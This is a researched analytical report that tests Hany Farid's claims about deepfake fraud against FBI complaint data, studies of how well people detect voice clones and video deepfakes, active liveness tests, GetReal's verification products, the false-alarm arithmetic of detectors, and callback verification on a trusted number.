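Farid's October 2025 article cites a much bigger number from a more neutral source, the FBI. He wrote that people had filed more than 4.2 million fraud reports with the FBI since 2020, with over $50.5 billion in losses and "a growing portion stemming from deepfake scams". The annual losses for 2020 to 2024 in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) add up to the same total: $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024. These losses cover every kind of complaint that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes, including ransomware and goods that never arrived.

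The claim of a "growing portion" is harder to support. The centre had no separate category for AI in 2023 or 2024, so its published totals could not show what portion came from deepfakes or whether that portion was growing. Farid may have been relying on the FBI official he quoted.

The FBI published its first count of AI-related complaints in April 2026. It recorded 22,364 of them for 2025, about 2% of the roughly one million complaints it received. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. Investment scams made up $632 million of those AI-related losses, and in these scams AI can mean a chatbot that writes messages or a fake celebrity endorsement.

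The frauds that Farid warns companies about make up a small part of the count:

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | All losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Employment | 24,688 | $363 million | 691 | $12.6 million |

Business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, is the category closest to the Arup fraud. About one in 180 of these complaints involved AI. The average loss in those cases was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the category as a whole. This may only be because companies investigate bigger losses more thoroughly and so discover the AI more often.

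The employment figure is a poor measure of impostor candidates. The FBI illustrates it with a description of mismatched lips, coughs and sneezes that repeats the June 2022 warning almost word for word, but the category probably also includes job seekers cheated by fake employers. Of the year's employment complaints, 246 came from people aged 17 or younger, who are unlikely to have been hiring. The dollar losses also miss much of the harm from impostors, who the FBI says generally want access to company networks.

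The count probably misses many cases too. According to PPC Land, the FBI applied the AI label only when the complainant mentioned AI, and a victim who never realised that a voice was cloned wouldn't mention it. Other victims may wrongly blame AI for an ordinary con. The official figures support Farid's claim that AI-enabled fraud is a real and costly problem, but they can't yet confirm that it is growing. A second year of data will allow a first comparison, but a rise could partly mean that more victims had learned to suspect AI.

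## Experiments on detection, and the defences Farid recommends

The FBI's count includes only the AI use that victims noticed. Experiments can measure how often people notice, because the researchers know which voices and faces are fake.

### Cloned voices

Farid told the senators that people mistook a voice clone for the real speaker 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only 60% of the time. Both figures come from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), which he wrote with two Berkeley colleagues. They used recordings of 220 American speakers to clone each voice with ElevenLabs, a service that costs as little as $5 a month, and tested 604 people in two studies.

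In the first study, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't simply saying yes to everything. In the second study, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, so guessing would score 50%. Listeners were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

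The first result matters more for fraud, since an employee who takes a call from the boss usually isn't wondering whether the voice is synthetic. That result doesn't mean 80% of cloned calls would succeed, because the listeners had never met the speakers and the clips averaged about five seconds. Someone who has worked with the finance chief for ten years might notice more.

Longer, unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% on clips of people reading aloud and 77% on clips of people answering open questions. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This advice is easy to follow, but the evidence for it is weak because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and neither length nor lack of a script had a statistically significant effect when the researchers analysed the two together.

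Farid disclosed his role at GetReal in the 2024 preprint of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, but the main finding doesn't rest on his work alone. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, other researchers found that listeners tended to call clones human. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but didn't make listeners more accurate at identifying them.

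### Talking faces

Farid also told the senators that people do "only slightly better" than chance on videos of people talking. In most newer studies, people did better than that. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 200 people each judged 60 clips and were right about 74% of the time on YouTube videos and 78% on home videos. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named, which is close to what an employee has to decide on a call. They were right 81% of the time overall and 73% on fakes.

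These averages combine very different results for the programs that made the fakes. In *BabelFake* (October 2026), viewers took half of the face swaps from two programs for real, but only 11% of the fakes from one avatar program. They accepted 88% of the genuine videos. With one lip-sync program, they accepted 27% of the fakes that had synthetic speech and 67% of those that kept a real recording. The voice therefore did much to give away the fakes with synthetic speech, and voice clones are improving too.

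Lip-sync fakes can be even harder to spot. Ten viewers in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) spotted only 35% to 37% of them. Ten people are too few for a reliable figure, but a criminal needs only one program that works, so the worst results matter more to a company than the average. These tests support Farid's claim that people can't rely on their eyes, although "only slightly better" than chance understates how well people detected many of the fakes.

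All these people were judging recordings, and most knew that some clips were fake and had nothing to do but look for signs. An employee on a call is thinking about the payment or the candidate's answers. Calls also compress the sound and picture, which can remove traces of a fake, as Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) point out in *Discussion Paper*. However, a live deepfake has to stay convincing for a whole call, not just a short clip. These experiments cannot show how often a live impostor would succeed.

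### Software, and Farid's test with light

Most detection software looks for flaws in a video without asking the caller to do anything. Postiglione and colleagues ran 95 such detectors on the same two collections of videos. The detectors averaged 61% on the YouTube clips and 54% on the home videos, close to guessing and well below the human viewers. The detectors mostly erred by flagging real videos as fake, whereas people mostly erred by accepting fakes. These were academic detectors, and a company would buy the best one it could find rather than an average one, but a good laboratory score may not carry over to real use. According to NIST's *GenAI*, a programme of the US standards institute, detectors perform 45% to 50% worse in real use than in academic tests.

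Farid's own approach in 2022 was to set the caller a test. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, started from the fact that a person on a video call sits in front of a light source, the computer screen, and that software can control it. The method has three steps:

1. The software changes the light from the caller's screen in a known pattern, for instance by making it flicker or change colour.
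2. It predicts how a real face in front of that screen should change. If the screen goes from blue to red, the skin should look slightly redder.
3. It measures the face in the incoming video and compares the changes with the prediction over time.

If the two don't match, the face on the video probably isn't the one in front of the screen. A whole sequence is more reliable than a single flash, since somebody switching on a lamp could also brighten a face once. Farid told Kahn that a live deepfake would either fail to reproduce the lighting or do it too slowly.

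*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* notes that the effect on the face is subtle and that room light, the setting and makeup can interfere with it. The physical premise looks sound, though. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) describes a threat to privacy that relies on the same light as Farid's method, a system that infers what is on people's screens from the light on their faces during video calls.

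Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of an active test but looked for a clearer signal than skin colour. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* proposes showing a shape on the screen and looking for its reflection in the caller's eyes. The shape appeared in real eyes and not in fakes from two programs, but the real recordings came from only two people, sitting about 30 centimetres from the camera. Xie and Luo (2024), in *Shaking the Fake*, made the caller's phone vibrate and checked whether the face blurred as it should. They report more than 95% accuracy with 15 participants, but the method works only when the caller is using a phone. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a system that tracks where the caller is looking. It reached 83% accuracy, but with lighting that its developers thought would be nearly impossible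 to arrange outside a controlled setting. These results support active testing in general, but they don't show how reliable Farid's version would be in an ordinary office.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports the most recent live test. Six people took part in 108 sessions. They appeared as themselves in a third of the sessions and used a face swap from one of two public programs in the rest. In each session they first held still, then followed random instructions, such as to turn their heads, smile or cover part of their face.

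The researchers scored the video throughout with an existing detector and measured how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine session. It did so 88% of the time while people held still and 99% when the researchers averaged its scores over the gestures, compared with 50% for guessing. The complete system let through two of 72 fakes but rejected four of 36 genuine people (11%).

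Asking people to move therefore still helps, but some requests help more than others. Head turns had some of the best scores, although six people are too few to establish a ranking. Covering the face with a hand worked less well than holding still against one of the two programs, which suggests that the FBI's hand-waving tip can go out of date. However, Firc and colleagues measured what software could detect, and a human interviewer might still see something odd.

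### GetReal's move to checking identities

GetReal's first products were designed to detect fakes. AAP reported that when the platform launched in 2025, GetReal Protect analysed calls and raised alerts, while the company's investigators handled complex incidents through a separate service. Farid told IT Brew that the voice analysis checks whether "a person in a physical, three-dimensional space" is talking, and that face swaps leave signs of warping. He also said there was "no silver bullet" and that each technique sometimes performs badly.

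By September 2025, GetReal Security's software worked in Microsoft Teams and Cisco Webex, according to Biometric Update's *GetReal Security broadens its real-time deepfake umbrella to Teams and Webex*. It also checked for known fraudulent remote workers, a check that can expose an impostor even when the video is genuine.

On 18 May 2026 GetReal added continuous identity verification, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *GetReal Security*. After people consent and enrol, the software checks throughout each call that the participant still matches the enrolled identity. According to TechInformed, the software also continues to check whether the participant is synthetic.

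This change makes the product useful against more kinds of fraud. A company that enrolled a candidate at the first interview could notice if someone else turned up for the job, with or without a deepfake. But an impostor who enrols under a stolen identity will match that enrolment from then on. A good enough deepfake of the finance chief would also match the finance chief's enrolled face, so the system would still have to detect the fake or rely on something other than the face and voice. Farid made a similar point to IT Brew, advising financial companies to stop relying on face and voice biometrics alone and to combine identity verification with deepfake detection.

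Chowdhry's article gives GetReal's figures for deepfake losses but no detection or false alarm rate for the company's software, GetReal Protect. No independent test of the software's accuracy appears to be public. Customers may have run their own trials, but outsiders can't tell whether it is better than the academic detectors that did badly on home videos.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if impostors are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company holds 10,000 video interviews, 50 of them with impostors who use live deepfakes. Its detector catches 90% of the impostors and has a 1% false alarm rate. It correctly flags 45 impostors and misses five. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 genuine candidates, so fewer than a third of its roughly 145 alarms are correct.

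The table compares this example with two others. The second has more impostors, and the third uses the rates from Firc and colleagues' small experiment.

| Impostors in 10,000 interviews | Impostors caught | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 50 | 97% | 11% | About 49 | About 1,100 | 4% |

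If one candidate in ten is an impostor, the same detector is right about nine out of ten candidates it flags, but a company can't learn from the surveys of employers how many impostors to expect. A vendor who advertises only the share of fakes caught leaves out the share of real candidates wrongly flagged, which is the most important number when fakes are rare.

An alarm is therefore a reason to check a candidate's identity, but rejecting everyone the software flags would turn away about 100 honest people in the first example. False alarms cause a different problem on payment calls. Frankovits and Mirsky warn that an employee may carry on with a flagged call for fear that the software is wrong, especially if the caller appears to be an angry boss. That fear is reasonable if most earlier alarms were false.

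### Farid's advice in 2022 and 2025

Kahn's 2022 article collected tests that anyone could try during a call. One, which it attributed to experts in general, was to ask the caller to turn in complete profile. Besides the flashlight test, Farid recommended that people on very important calls text a number they know belongs to the person and ask whether they are on a video call with them. He and the deepfake researcher Yisroel Mirsky thought such tests were worth the trouble mainly when a lot was at stake.

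In October 2025 Farid listed four "weapons" against deepfakes: content credentials (information attached to a file that records where it came from), forensics, regulation and detection services. The list omits the second-channel check. He introduced it as "the technology side", so he may not have changed his mind about the check, but a reader using the list to protect a finance department would have missed his cheapest and most durable suggestion.

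| Measure | When | Would it still work if faces and voices became indistinguishable from real ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the head | 2022 | No, once live software can produce a convincing profile |
| Shine a light on the face | 2022 | No, once live software can reproduce the lighting in time |
| Text a known number | 2022 | Yes, if the real person controls that number |
| Content credentials | 2022, as an idea for live calls; 2025 | Yes, for genuine material that carries them |
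| Forensics and detection services | 2025 | Only while software can find traces that people can't |
| Regulation | 2025 | It may deter some misuse, but it can't identify a caller |

A fake that fools every human viewer may still leave traces that software can detect. In *BabelFake*, fakes that deceived more people also tended to be harder for detectors, but the link was only moderate. In 2023, Frankovits and Mirsky called the search for such traces "a losing battle" and expected methods that rely on them alone to fail within years. That hasn't fully happened. In Firc and colleagues' experiment, a 2023 detector still did fairly well on face swaps it hadn't been trained on. But the experiment tested it against only two programs, so a company can't assume that fakes made with the next program will be as easy to detect.

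Content credentials could stay effective longer than detection tools because they prove where genuine material came from instead of trying to spot fakes. They are of little use for labelling fakes, because a fraudster can choose software that adds no label. They are also harder to apply to live calls than to files. In 2022 Farid wanted C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, to extend it to live video, but admitted, "I don't see immediately how to do it."

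The second-channel check avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the quality of the picture. Frankovits and Mirsky also recommended confirming whether the real person is on a call at that moment. Ringing the finance chief on a known number would probably have stopped the Arup fraud, whether the video was live or recorded. The check can fail if a criminal has taken over the phone or if the employee uses a number that the caller supplied. It also works only if the employee makes the call, so a company would do better to require it for every large or unusual payment than to rely on employees to call when they feel suspicious.

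Calling back on a trusted number helps much less with hiring, because the employer has no such number for a stranger and the applicant supplies the one on the CV. Farid told IT Brew that companies should verify identities and check for deepfakes during onboarding. An employer can also call a former workplace on a number it has found independently, or meet the candidate in person before handing over a laptop. A face-to-face meeting would defeat a live deepfake however good the software became, but an impostor could still bring false papers or send somebody else.
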